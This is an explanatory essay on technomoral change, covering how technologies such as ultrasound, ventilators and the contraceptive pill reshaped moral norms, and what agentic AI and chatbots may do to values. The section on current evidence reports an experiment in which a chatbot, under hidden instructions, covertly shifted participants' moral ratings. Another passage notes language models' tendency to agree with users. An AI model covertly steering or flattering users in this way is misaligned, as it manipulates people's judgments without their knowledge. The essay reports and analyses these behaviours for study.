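# Technomoral change: how technology alters moral values, and what this means for AI

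## What is technomoral change, and can it be foreseen?

Technomoral change is change in a society's moral beliefs, norms or values that a technology helps cause. Philosophers of technology, many of them Dutch, have developed the idea since the 2000s. People judge a new drug or machine by moral standards, such as the importance of privacy or the right of adults to run their own lives. The technology can help change those standards, though most debate about technology treats them as fixed. A society may then later approve of a technology that it would have condemned by its earlier values, and it is unclear which judgment should have guided the decision to build it.

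Here, morality means social morality, or what people in fact believe and practise as good or right. One can accept that technology changes it without taking a view on what really is good or right. John Danaher (2021), in *Axiological Futurism*, points out that even a believer in timeless moral truths must grant that people's awareness of those truths has varied. Most societies, for example, once ranked slaves and women below property-owning men. Many ethicists have nevertheless avoided the subject. Tsjalling Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, attributes this to a fear of relativism. He cites Kant, who held that morality cannot change because people could then rightly condemn someone today for what was a duty yesterday. Describing a change in belief does not have this consequence. A historian can report that sexual morals changed after the contraceptive pill without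 saying whether they improved.

A value is a shared standard of what is good, and a norm is a rule about what one must, may or must not do. Trust is a value, and keeping promises is a norm that serves it. A norm can disappear while the value it served remains. In Swierstra's youth, a good host offered guests a cigarette. A host who did so today would shock them, though people still value hospitality. Only a change in a society's shared values or norms counts as technomoral change. Millions of people can start using a technology without changing their moral judgments, and some may come to judge differently without any change in the norms they share with their neighbours.

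### Routine, dispute, new routine

Swierstra takes his account of the process from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who thought that people act first and reflect when acting runs into trouble. On this view, morality consists mostly of routines that nobody notices. Each began as a deliberate answer to a conflict or to the question of how to live, and people later came to follow it without thinking. *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, by Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink (2009), borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A normal person with an obnoxious colleague never thinks of killing him, so he never has to decide that it would be wrong. People notice a routine when somebody breaks it, when it conflicts with another routine, or when it gives no usable answer to a new problem. Then they start to argue, and the paper uses the word "ethics" only for this arguing.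 It calls ethics "hot" morality and morality "cold" ethics. In debates about new technology, health and safety are usually cold values, while the medical use of embryonic stem cells is a hot topic.

Organ transplantation shows the whole sequence. Surgeons may not take vital organs from a living donor, but a transplant is unlikely to succeed once the donor's bodily functions have completely ceased. While death was defined as the end of those functions, surgeons could not obey the rule and still expect a transplant to work. Medicine then adopted a new definition, brain death, which allowed surgeons to take organs from bodies that the old definition counted as alive. Later, ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses immune reactions, made transplants a mainstream treatment. Patients began to claim them as a right, and donor organs ran short. Swierstra reports that the Dutch have argued since the 1970s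 about whether to deal with the shortage by changing technology (artificial organs, animal organs) or by changing morals (presumed consent, or organs only for those willing to donate).

Settling one dispute therefore helped to open another, and the surgical technique did not determine the answer to either. A society can restore the fit between a technology and its morals by adapting either or both, and Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink insist that the technology never determines which it does. Their account therefore explains why an argument starts better than it explains how the argument will end. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, object that existing accounts do not fully explain the disruption either.

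### Hard and soft impacts

Swierstra counts changes in morality among the "soft" impacts of technology. An impact is "hard" if people can measure it, nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, and its cause is clear. The explosion of a nuclear reactor is an example. Soft impacts are changes in experience, relations and norms whose worth and cause people dispute. Swierstra's oldest example is Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory and give the masses access to knowledge meant for natural rulers. Most modern readers would call the second effect an improvement, and such disagreement about whether a change is good is the usual difficulty with soft impacts. Swierstra (2015) acknowledges in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* that the difference between hard and soft is a matter of degree.

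Policy deals mostly with hard impacts. According to *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality* (Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding, 2010), many of the tools for anticipating the effects of new technologies look at health, environment and safety, and pay much less attention to roles, norms and identities. Hard impacts are easier to regulate because an agency that faces a measurable, agreed harm with a known cause knows what to limit and whom to hold liable. Liberal societies regard questions about the good life as private, so an official who raised them would seem to be imposing a personal taste. Swierstra thinks the neglect of soft impacts is becoming a bigger problem, because people in affluent societies have the means to pursue self-realization and because technologies are becoming more "intimate".

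AI has both hard and soft impacts, and they can be difficult to tell apart. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses several of the following medical examples. If several AI programs handle a patient's treatment, each working from the output of the one before, an early misreading could end in a wrong dose. The injury would be a hard impact because it is measurable and nobody would defend it, even though responsibility may be difficult to assign when errors compound along the chain. Loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI is also measurable, and there is already some evidence of it from colonoscopy, but people could disagree about how much it matters if the AI is always available. A patient who is used to a chatbot that is polite at any hour might also begin to find the human doctor curt. This effect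 is soft on at least two of the tests. A survey might detect the patient's impatience, but people could disagree about whether it is bad (perhaps the doctor *was* too curt), and the cause is uncertain because many other services have taught people to expect instant answers.

### The stock arguments

Disputes over new technologies are surprisingly repetitive. In 2007 Swierstra and the technology researcher Arie Rip listed the recurring arguments, which they called NEST-ethics, after "new and emerging science and technology". Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink condense and apply this list.

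A dispute typically opens with a promise about consequences. Sceptics can reply that the promise is hype, that the side effects will outweigh the benefits, that something else would work better, or that the promised result is not good. Opponents make most of the arguments from rights, to protect individuals against claims of collective benefit, but promoters also appeal to rights when they say that adults may buy whatever harms nobody else. Hardly anyone rejects the other side's principle outright. People usually argue that it does not apply to the technology, that it supports the opposite conclusion, or that a weightier principle overrides it.

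Questions of justice tend to come up once people have more or less accepted the technology and want to know who will get it. Promoters answer that the benefits will trickle down, and critics reply that this will happen only with political help. Arguments about the good life concern how much control over fate is desirable. Promoters like to invoke Prometheus. Critics warn against playing God, making monsters, using technical fixes for social problems, and repeating the mistake of the sorcerer's apprentice, who set loose powers he could not control.

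Other arguments concern technology and morality in general. One is that a technology is inevitable, either because progress follows its own logic or because competition leaves no one a choice. Another is that society has already accepted something essentially similar. If there is no such precedent, promoters predict that people will get used to the technology and stop feeling uneasy about it. Opponents respond with slippery slope arguments.

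Most of these arguments appear in debates about AI. The claim that a laboratory that slows down will only hand the lead to a less careful rival is a competitive version of the argument from inevitability. Comparing chatbots in schools to pocket calculators is an argument from precedent. Critics who say that AI companions treat loneliness, a social problem, with a product are objecting to a technical fix. The fear of losing control to machines is much older than computers. In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler asked whether people were building their own successors.

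Recognizing a stock argument does not refute it. The warning that a technology will escape control is as old as the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, but a system may still do so. Readers can use the inventory to anticipate arguments, but not to judge whether they are sound. Promoters say that the technology will serve existing values and opponents say that it threatens them, so both, as Swierstra notes, measure it against current morality. Of the arguments in the inventory, only the habituation argument allows for moral change, and it treats the change as surrender to the inevitable.

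### Writing a technomoral scenario

A technomoral scenario is a reasoned story of how a technology and the morality around it might change each other. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink work through the example of an imaginary pill that lets people eat all they want without gaining weight.

The work begins by describing present morality, which in the Netherlands at the time included two rival views of obesity. The moralizing view held that a healthy weight is each person's own duty, that obesity shows a weak will, and that nobody else should have to pay for it. The other view, popular among policy makers and scientists, was that people's surroundings are to blame and the state should change them.

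The next step is to introduce the pill and use the inventory to generate the dispute. Promoters promise an end to obesity and its costs, and add that nobody has grounds to deny others the right to use the pill. Moralists are outraged. They say slimness used to show self-control and loses its worth once anyone can buy it, and that a person who swaps dependence on the body for dependence on a drug has gained no autonomy. The promoters reply that willpower was the best tool available before medicine produced a better one. The policy camp objects that poorer people, who suffer most from obesity, may be unable to afford the pill, that governments will lose interest in healthier surroundings, and that a life on permanent medication is not health. Neither the moralists nor the policy camp accepts the pill as a neutral means to an agreed end, because "healthy weight" had always meant healthy weight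 *through effort* or *through a better environment*, and the pill separates the goal from those means.

The next step is to anticipate the settlement, and here the authors say they are on "very thin ice". They offer two guides, robustness and feasibility. Abstract principles such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm have proved useful in many settings and change slowly; their interpretation in a particular practice, such as the rule that patients must give informed consent, changes faster; and answers to concrete questions, such as whether to ask a ten-year-old for consent, change fastest. An outcome is therefore more plausible if people can reconcile it with the robust principles. Feasibility matters because people take a norm seriously when they can follow it without undue burden. A technology that makes something possible can therefore also make it obligatory, and one that makes an effort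 unnecessary can weaken the norm that required it.

In the scenario that follows from this reasoning, doctors at first prescribe the pill only to the pathologically obese, because withholding it would harm them. But no sharp line separates a disease from a bad habit, so others demand the same treatment in the name of equality. The rest buy it online, and the pill becomes a lifestyle drug. People come to see obesity as a disease rather than a sin, exercise as a waste of time, and self-control as a quaint form of masochism. Enthusiasts celebrate "the liberation of fun". People keep every robust principle but reinterpret it to suit the pill.

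Using a moral belief's pedigree to judge its robustness has a serious exception, which the authors acknowledge in a footnote. The belief in a natural hierarchy between men and women had an ancient pedigree, yet it has lost considerable force within a few decades. A forecaster who relied on pedigree would have missed one of the largest moral changes of the twentieth century.

One remedy is to write several stories. In *Obesity in 2020*, Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) wrote three, varying whether genetic research yields a cure or only better prevention. They asked the same five questions about each future, covering new possibilities, rights and duties, responsibilities, the sharing of burdens and benefits, and ideas of the good life. A supporter of the morality that has prevailed in each future narrates its story, which kept Swierstra and Keulartz from slipping in their own moral views.

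The pill appears in only one of the three futures. In the other two, the Dutch health council recommends in 2012 that everyone take regular genetic tests. In one, politicians reject the recommendation, tell people to buy their own tests, and make help for obese people conditional on self-care. In the other, they accept it, and the new genetic knowledge makes it almost impossible for sellers and advertisers of junk food to deny that they share the blame. Much the same science therefore supports opposite moral views, depending on which view was stronger when the science arrived.

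### The doctor, the patient and the agents

Ranisch and Salloch apply this kind of thinking to agentic AI, meaning networks of AI programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. They distinguish *morally relevant* consequences from *moral* ones. A leak of patient records is morally relevant because it violates a standard people already hold. If patients came to expect less confidentiality, the standard itself would have changed, which is a moral consequence. Ranisch and Salloch work through the ways technology can affect decisions, relationships and perception, rather than following the scenario steps. They call the result "informed speculation", a phrase borrowed from Danaher.

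Some of their possibilities concern duty. If AI agents become better diagnosticians than doctors, a doctor who doesn't use them may look negligent, so using them may change from an option to an obligation. Patients may give up privacy for effective care, since the agents need wide access to their data. Other possibilities concern what people expect of a doctor. Language models tend to sound confident and to agree with the user, and patients used to this may lose respect for a doctor who admits to being unsure. If patients also find the machine's simulated empathy as satisfying as a person's, they may come to see empathy as a matter of technique, and human presence may lose some of its special standing in medicine.

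Ranisch and Salloch also ask which of these changes follow from the technology itself and which depend on how people use it. Opaque systems may be inherently at odds with informed consent, because patients cannot meaningfully consent to what nobody can explain to them. Attitudes to error could change in either direction. Excellent machines might make human mistakes seem unforgivable, or people might become more tolerant after seeing both machines and doctors fail. The distinction is useful to designers because they can do something about effects that depend on use, while an inherent effect may be a reason not to introduce the system at all. However, Ranisch and Salloch's predictions are so cautious that they are hard to contradict. They do not say how likely any of the changes is, and they acknowledge that only a few such networks have been tested in healthcare so far.

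### Exploring without predicting

Danaher proposes a much wider inquiry of the same kind, which he calls axiological futurism (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). He defines it as the systematic and explicit study of the range of values that future human and post-human civilisations might hold, and of how a civilisation might move within that range. It can be descriptive (how values are likely to change) or normative (how they should change). He criticises other futurists, such as those who study climate change or superintelligent AI, because they often expect enormous technical change but assume that people will still care about roughly what they care about now. He focuses on values more than duties because he thinks that values come first. For example, someone who does not believe that animals can suffer harm will see no direct duties towards them. He accepts that others may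 challenge this step.

The obesity scenarios start from one technology in one country and look about a decade ahead, while Danaher's axiological futurism starts from values and need not begin with any particular device. The scenarios are more detailed, describing who will object and in what words. Axiological futurism could in principle identify a value that no present camp holds, which is difficult for the scenarios because they build future disputes out of present ones. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, argues that the programme ought to focus on disagreement and on comparing different axiologies. That would bring it closer to the Dutch scenarios, which are built mainly around disagreement.

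One objection is that all this is guesswork. Danaher replies that the aim is to map possibilities and plan for them, not to forecast precisely. Another is that people cannot think beyond their own morality, to which he replies that historians of science can understand phlogiston without believing in it. Philip Brey's *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), however, argues that only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome the uncertainty about emerging technologies. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink think prediction is impossible, partly because the future depends on choices people have yet to make, and a prediction can influence those choices.

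A method that isn't meant to predict can't be faulted for wrong predictions, which is a reason for some suspicion. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink even count it as an advantage that different users of their method will imagine different things. But the method can still be tested against one of their reasons for writing scenarios, which is to spare policy makers surprises like the European distrust of Monsanto's genetically modified crops. A set of scenarios succeeds in this if it described the dispute that eventually broke out, which anyone can check afterwards. Obesity would be a good first test, because effective weight-loss drugs are now in wide use.

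A second measure is whether the exercise changes a decision while the technology is still easy to alter. Once a technology is established, people have interests in it and claim rights to it, and the morality that developed around it seems self-evident. For agentic medicine, the test would be whether developers build in points where patients make real choices, as Ranisch and Salloch recommend, before hospitals come to depend on systems without them.

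Swierstra and his co-authors care most about improving moral judgement, which is also the hardest of their aims to assess. They favour neither present nor future morals by default. They argue for deliberating early by comparison with John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. They argue that people who do not yet live with a technology have no stake in the way of life it will create, and so can think about it more freely. This is only half convincing, because those people do have a stake in the way of life it would replace. The co-authors admit this, but answer that trying to imagine other moralities is still worthwhile. Perhaps it is, but feeling broader-minded after a workshop is weak evidence of better judgement. Swierstra and his co-authors themselves called the obesity pill example a "proof of principle". To give the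 method a track record, somebody would have to check the old scenarios and count the disputes they missed.

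## How does a technology change a value?

A device can affect people's moral judgement before anyone argues about it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek attributes this to technological mediation, in which using a technology shapes what people perceive and how they choose. His best-known example is obstetric ultrasound, which *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) treats as a model case. A scan shows the foetus as a separate being, although it depends entirely on the mother's body. The scan also provides measurements, such as the thickness of the fold at the nape of the neck, that can indicate a congenital disease. The foetus becomes a possible patient, and where abortion is available, the disease becomes something the parents could prevent. Parents who would once have just expected a child now have to choose whether to have it.

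The scan does not settle what they should choose. People who already regard a foetus as a child will probably take the picture as confirmation, while others may see a patient whose suffering they ought to prevent. Verbeek therefore gives technology "an active, though not a final, role in morality". Philosophers in this tradition also use the term "moral hermeneutics" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation) to mean that people make sense of a new technology with the values they already have, and revise those values as they do so. For this reason, *Moral hermeneutics and technology* (Kudina, 2024) treats morality as a dynamic ecosystem.

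So far, only individual parents have come to see their situation differently. A shared norm would change if, for example, people began to blame parents who refused the scan.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra describe six mechanisms of technomoral change. One is altered perception, two concern decisions, and three concern relationships. The examples below are theirs, except the one about doctors and AI, which comes from Ranisch and Salloch.

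| What changes | Historical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Ventilators let doctors keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working | Software can send messages to a person's loved ones |
| Costs of decisions | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky | Deepfakes make it harder to find out what is true |
| Possible relationships | Transport and telephones connected people with distant strangers | Robots and chatbots become possible companions |
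| Expectations within relationships | Email led employers to expect quick replies | Patients may expect doctors to use AI |
| Balance of power | Online prices strengthened car buyers against dealers | Governments depend on private companies' software |
| Perception | Ultrasound showed the foetus as a possible patient | Living with robots may lead people to see human irrationality as a defect |

Each of these mechanisms can weaken or reinforce a norm, and the same phone can do both. Anonymous social media accounts make it less risky to break the norm of politeness. Phone cameras can make it riskier for a girl from a strict religious community to break that community's norms, because anyone present could record and share what she does.

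Domestic appliances are a harder case because researchers disagree about what happened. Some argue that washing machines and prepared meals freed women to take paid work, and that people then came to expect them to do so. Others argue that the machines raised standards of cleanliness, so women did more washing and stayed at home. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts, since expectations changed in both. But anyone forecasting the effect of a household robot would need to know which was right.

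Some of the examples are also stronger evidence of changed behaviour than of changed values. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople used to lie to customers and invent reasons for them to hurry, but became more honest once buyers could compare prices and hang up the phone. This is an improvement, but the salespeople may have become more honest only because they could no longer profit from lying, without changing their minds about it.

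Danaher and Sætra acknowledge that the mechanisms overlap and that one moral change can cause another. They cite the economist Marina Adshade, who argues that contraception reduced the taboo on sex before marriage. Some of the people who then had sex before marriage used no contraception, or their contraception failed. In her account, this led to more births to unmarried parents, which helped to reduce the stigma of having children outside marriage.

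### The concept of brain death

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that the taxonomy leaves out concepts. Ventilators gave doctors the option of keeping a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, but doctors still had to decide what they owed that patient. The concept of brain death helped them justify disconnecting the patient, or removing organs while the heart was still beating. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink call concepts "second-order mediators" because people use them to turn a change in options, relationships or perceptions into definite rights and duties.

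The new definition of death came only after more than a decade of confusion in hospitals. Ventilators arrived in the early 1950s, and some of the patients on them showed no brain activity. Halsband (2025) notes in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* that these patients were dead if judged by breathing and brain activity, but alive if judged by heartbeat.

Nickel and colleagues document the confusion over how to define death. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom "we had no language". In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that doctors would have to define death themselves. One American newspaper concluded that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could stop. Specialists who met in 1966 still disagreed about whether to redefine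 death. A Harvard committee proposed criteria for death in 1968, and much of the profession soon accepted them, though critics thought the demand for organs had influenced the committee too much.

Researchers in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch programme, also often discuss brain death. In the *Introduction* to the programme's book, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may lead people to revise it. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) distinguish three forms in the closing chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*. People may have no suitable concept (a gap), several that conflict (an overlap), or one that seems to fit but clashes with what they value on reflection (a misalignment). The ventilated patient looks like an overlap, since "dead" and "alive" both seemed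 to apply, but for Fisher it was a gap. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson fears a misalignment if people extend to robots the concept of a being that others can wrong.

A new concept may not end the disruption for good. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (2026), a newer method of preserving organs has reopened the debate about death. Doctors declare a donor dead because circulation has irreversibly stopped, then use equipment outside the body to restore circulation to part of it. In one version, they clamp the vessels that lead to the brain. Restoring circulation makes it harder to explain in what sense the stop was irreversible.

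It is less clear how much technomoral change depends on concepts. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink distinguish a weak thesis (concepts often mediate moral change), a moderate one (they always do) and a strong one (moral change always requires new or modified concepts). They find the moderate thesis plausible. On that view, if smartphones merely lead people to expect quick replies, morality has not changed until somebody applies a concept such as duty. This seems too strict, because a worker whose colleagues resent slow answers is subject to a norm whether or not anyone calls it a duty. The weak thesis therefore fits the evidence better. Concepts can also keep morality stable. If people continue to reserve the concept of "moral rights" for human beings, intelligent machines may not change that part of morality.

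### From one case to a shared value

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, explain how one person's reinterpretation of a value can spread to a whole society. Like Swierstra, they start from Dewey, and they treat values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience, partly share, and use to judge situations. A technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. They try out their existing values on it, as a scientist tries out a hypothesis, and three things can follow.

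People may reinterpret a value to fit a particular case, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. In 2013 Google introduced Glass, a pair of internet-connected spectacles with a camera. Google understood privacy as control over information and promised the wearer this control. That did not help the people around the wearer, who could be on a date or in a locker room and not know whether the device was recording them. They began to describe privacy in other ways, for example as the ordinary courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

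If the new interpretation spreads to other situations, the result is value adaptation. The main example is the right to be forgotten. At first, permanent storage seemed a virtue of the internet. But then a teacher could lose a job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles, and a criminal sentence served long ago could appear at the top of the search results for someone's name. People asked websites to remove such material, some went to court, and in 2014 European law recognised a right to have it removed.

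The third possibility is value emergence, in which people articulate a new value when existing ones do not resolve the situation. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of sustainability. The term dates from German forestry in 1713, but the value became a global concern only in the late twentieth century, after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters damaged people's belief in continuous progress.

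These categories are hard to apply. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten could fit any of them, because a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind. Explainability, the demand that people be able to learn why an AI system reached a decision, is also hard to classify. It is probably better described as an adaptation of an older value than as a new one, because citizens have long expected judges and officials to give reasons. That expectation needed no special name while every decision-maker was a person who could be asked, but machine learning can produce systems whose workings even their developers cannot translate into reasons.

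On this account, technology sets the conditions for value change, and people's inquiries produce the change. *Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) explores the account with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many interacting individuals. According to its entry in the CoMSES model library, the model reproduces moral revolutions, lock-in, long periods of stability, and different reactions to external shocks in different societies. This shows that the account can generate these patterns, but other accounts might do so too, and de Wildt and van de Poel call for comparisons.

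### Quiet changes and disruptive ones

Some moral changes cause years of argument and others hardly any. Nickel and colleagues think Swierstra's account of disturbed routines cannot explain the difference, for three reasons. First, routines can change without much argument. One can imagine people who praise chastity one year and reproductive autonomy the next, and who find the change no harder than moving from the country to the city. Second, disruption can occur without any change of routine. The mere prospect of a chip for selecting children's characteristics might frighten people into holding more tightly to their existing values. Third, a technology can leave several moralities side by side instead of replacing one with another, as Google Glass did with ideas of privacy. The difficulty then is that people have no common norm for settling conflicts.

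Their remedy is to look for moral uncertainty, in which people do not know which values apply or how to apply them, and are distressed because they have to act anyway. People respond with moral inquiry, a shared search for concepts and values that would settle the matter. A change is disruptive to the extent that it causes this uncertainty and inquiry. For example, software used to cheat on car emissions tests provoked a power struggle and widespread indignation, but it did not disrupt morality, because people had little doubt about what to think.

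This approach also draws attention to who is uncertain and about what. When home pregnancy tests appeared in the late 1970s, women could make decisions about a pregnancy before a doctor knew of it. Doctors worried about their own authority and about whether women could use the kits correctly, and one had already called for legislation in 1976. Some women travelled to another town to buy a test because buying one invited gossip. Nickel and colleagues call this uneven effect "differential disruption". They also quote a husband who sniffed the test his wife had handed him because he didn't know what it was. He is a much weaker example of moral uncertainty than the anaesthesiologists who turned to the Pope, because he was only puzzled about an object.

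Nickel and colleagues acknowledge a possible exception in social media, which may disrupt morality by *preventing* uncertainty. Each group talks mostly to itself, becomes sure of its own norms and facts, and never joins the others in shared inquiry. If so, a technology can change morality even when few people seem to be in doubt.

### Did the pill change sexual morality?

The contraceptive pill is the field's standard example and a good test of its causal claims. Danaher and Sætra report that effective contraception reduced the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%, although this figure covers effective contraception in general, not only the pill. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which the share of Americans who judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s.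 But American regulators approved the pill in 1960, so this comparison starts about a decade too late to show what people thought before it.

Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, calls the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality "alleged". He does not deny the effect, but he objects to explanations that go straight from a technology to a society's morals, because only individuals act. A proper explanation has to describe the situation the technology created, show why particular people responded as they did, and show how their responses together produced a new norm. Those people need not have intended or foreseen the result.

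Van de Poel sketches an explanation of how the pill changed sexual morality in the Netherlands, where it arrived in the early 1960s. The dominant sexual morality was still conservative, but many people's own values had probably already begun to shift. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones were unreliable and doctors did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable, so wanting to avoid abortions now gave them a reason to prescribe it. The pill was also less taboo because taking it was not directly connected to having sex and a woman could take it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it, and van de Poel thinks it unlikely that all of them wanted looser sexual morals.

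He concludes that the pill would have changed morality far less if it had only made casual sex safer, and points out that condoms had existed since the Middle Ages. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because he says himself that the older contraceptives were unreliable, and condoms also depend on the man's cooperation. But he is right that doctors who wanted fewer abortions and women who had no interest in a sexual revolution may have done a good deal to bring it about.

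If private values had already shifted, what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance could explain why the public norm lasted as long as it did. Everyone may follow a norm that they privately reject because each believes that the others support it. Van de Poel discusses this mechanism but does not apply it to the pill. In such a society, a technology might change a norm without changing anyone's personal values, by revealing how many people already reject it.

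Moral values also influenced the pill's development. Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for birth control, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped to fund the research behind it in the 1950s, and they already wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. The evidence supports the claim that the pill enabled and probably sped up a change that had other causes too, but it does not show how much of the change would have happened without the pill.

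### What the precedents can tell us about AI

Historical cases show how indirectly a technology can change a norm. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* gives the example of duelling in Britain. In the eighteenth century, British duellists gradually exchanged swords for pistols, which took less training. This opened duelling to middle-class men, and once tradesmen fought duels, the practice was no longer a good way to display a gentleman's honour. By the mid-nineteenth century it had died out. A forecaster in 1750 might reasonably have expected an easier weapon to lead to more duelling. The role of pistols in the decline is contested, however. The historian Robert Shoemaker found that the great majority of London duellists remained gentlemen, and he attributes the decline to a gentler ideal of manhood and to alternatives such as the courts.

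The precedents cannot show how likely AI is to change a given value. Hopster and colleagues deliberately began with large moral changes and then looked for technology's role in them. This is a sensible way to find mechanisms, but it doesn't measure how many technologies spread widely without changing morality much. Nickel and colleagues also warn that their own cases, all from twentieth-century medicine, cover a narrow range.

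AI's effects are also harder to trace than the pill's. A historian can date the pill's arrival in a country, count the women who took it and say what it did. A chatbot may change several times a year, and people may use it for anything from finding a recipe to confessing a secret. It can also discuss sexual morality with them. To establish a causal claim like the one about the pill, researchers would have to find out what people thought before they used the chatbot, what they think now, and what they believe their neighbours think.

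## Is AI already changing what people value?

So far there is plenty of evidence about AI use, some about individual moral judgments, and very little about shared norms over time. Evidence of use cannot show that values have changed, because people can use AI every day without judging anything differently. To show that AI has changed a person's judgment, researchers have to ask that person the same moral question before and after contact with AI, and compare the answers with those of people who did not have the same contact. A change in a shared norm is harder to establish, because a norm consists partly of what people expect of one another. The change would appear in what people blame each other for and in repeated surveys of what they accept, and researchers would then have to show that AI had contributed to it.

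### An experiment on moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change how wrong people think an act is. They analysed data from 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. In each of eight rounds, participants read about an event, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated from 1 to 9 how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same event again.

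In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event, with hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It was to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the rating was above 5, and aggravating factors, such as foreseeable harm, if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. In the other four rounds, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

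| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

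Only 26 people appear in the stricter row because the other 21 had rated every event they discussed 5 or higher. Ratings moved in the intended direction, by more than a point towards strictness and about half a point towards leniency, while the average for the neutral rounds barely changed.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could produce the same pattern as persuasion. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between, because a passing mood or a hasty answer made the first rating more extreme. The steady average in the neutral rounds does not rule this out, since high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would offset each other.

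Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral rounds into events with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings had changed significantly just after the conversation, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. But two weeks later, ratings of the high-rated events from the neutral rounds had fallen too, even though no chatbot had argued about them. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, because ratings of the events the chatbot had discussed stayed down over the same two weeks. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway. To find out how much, we would need to compare how far ratings of similar events moved from first to last with and without persuasion, and the paper does not give that comparison. The immediate effect is therefore much better supported than the lasting one.

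The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The standardized effect sizes rose, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third tests.

Another difficulty is that the neutral conversations were not about the events. Someone who spends five minutes thinking about a nepotistic manager may come up with excuses for him without a chatbot's help. A chatbot that discussed the same event without taking a side would have been a better control.

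Even the immediate effect is weaker evidence about *values* than the paper's title suggests. Teng and colleagues chose events that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, with only moderate confidence, so participants' opinions had room to change. A participant who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care about fairness as much as before but see more in his favour. The results on punishment fit this reading. Two weeks later, the persuasive conversations had no overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, although those who had heard the case for strictness wanted somewhat more punishment than at first.

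Participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the influence, though a person can notice an argument without liking the speaker any less. They also suggest that a chatbot's influence may outlast a human's, citing an earlier finding that conformity to others' opinions fades within three days. Their own experiment included no human persuader, so it could not test this.

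### Ordinary use

A larger experiment used a chatbot that had not been told to persuade anyone, which is closer to most people's situation when they ask one for advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a dilemma of this kind. The participants' judgments tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have judged the same way without it. However, each participant saw only one answer, from an early model, and the researchers did not test whether the influence lasted.

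Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most (84%) said they used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness only narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.03), but it remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

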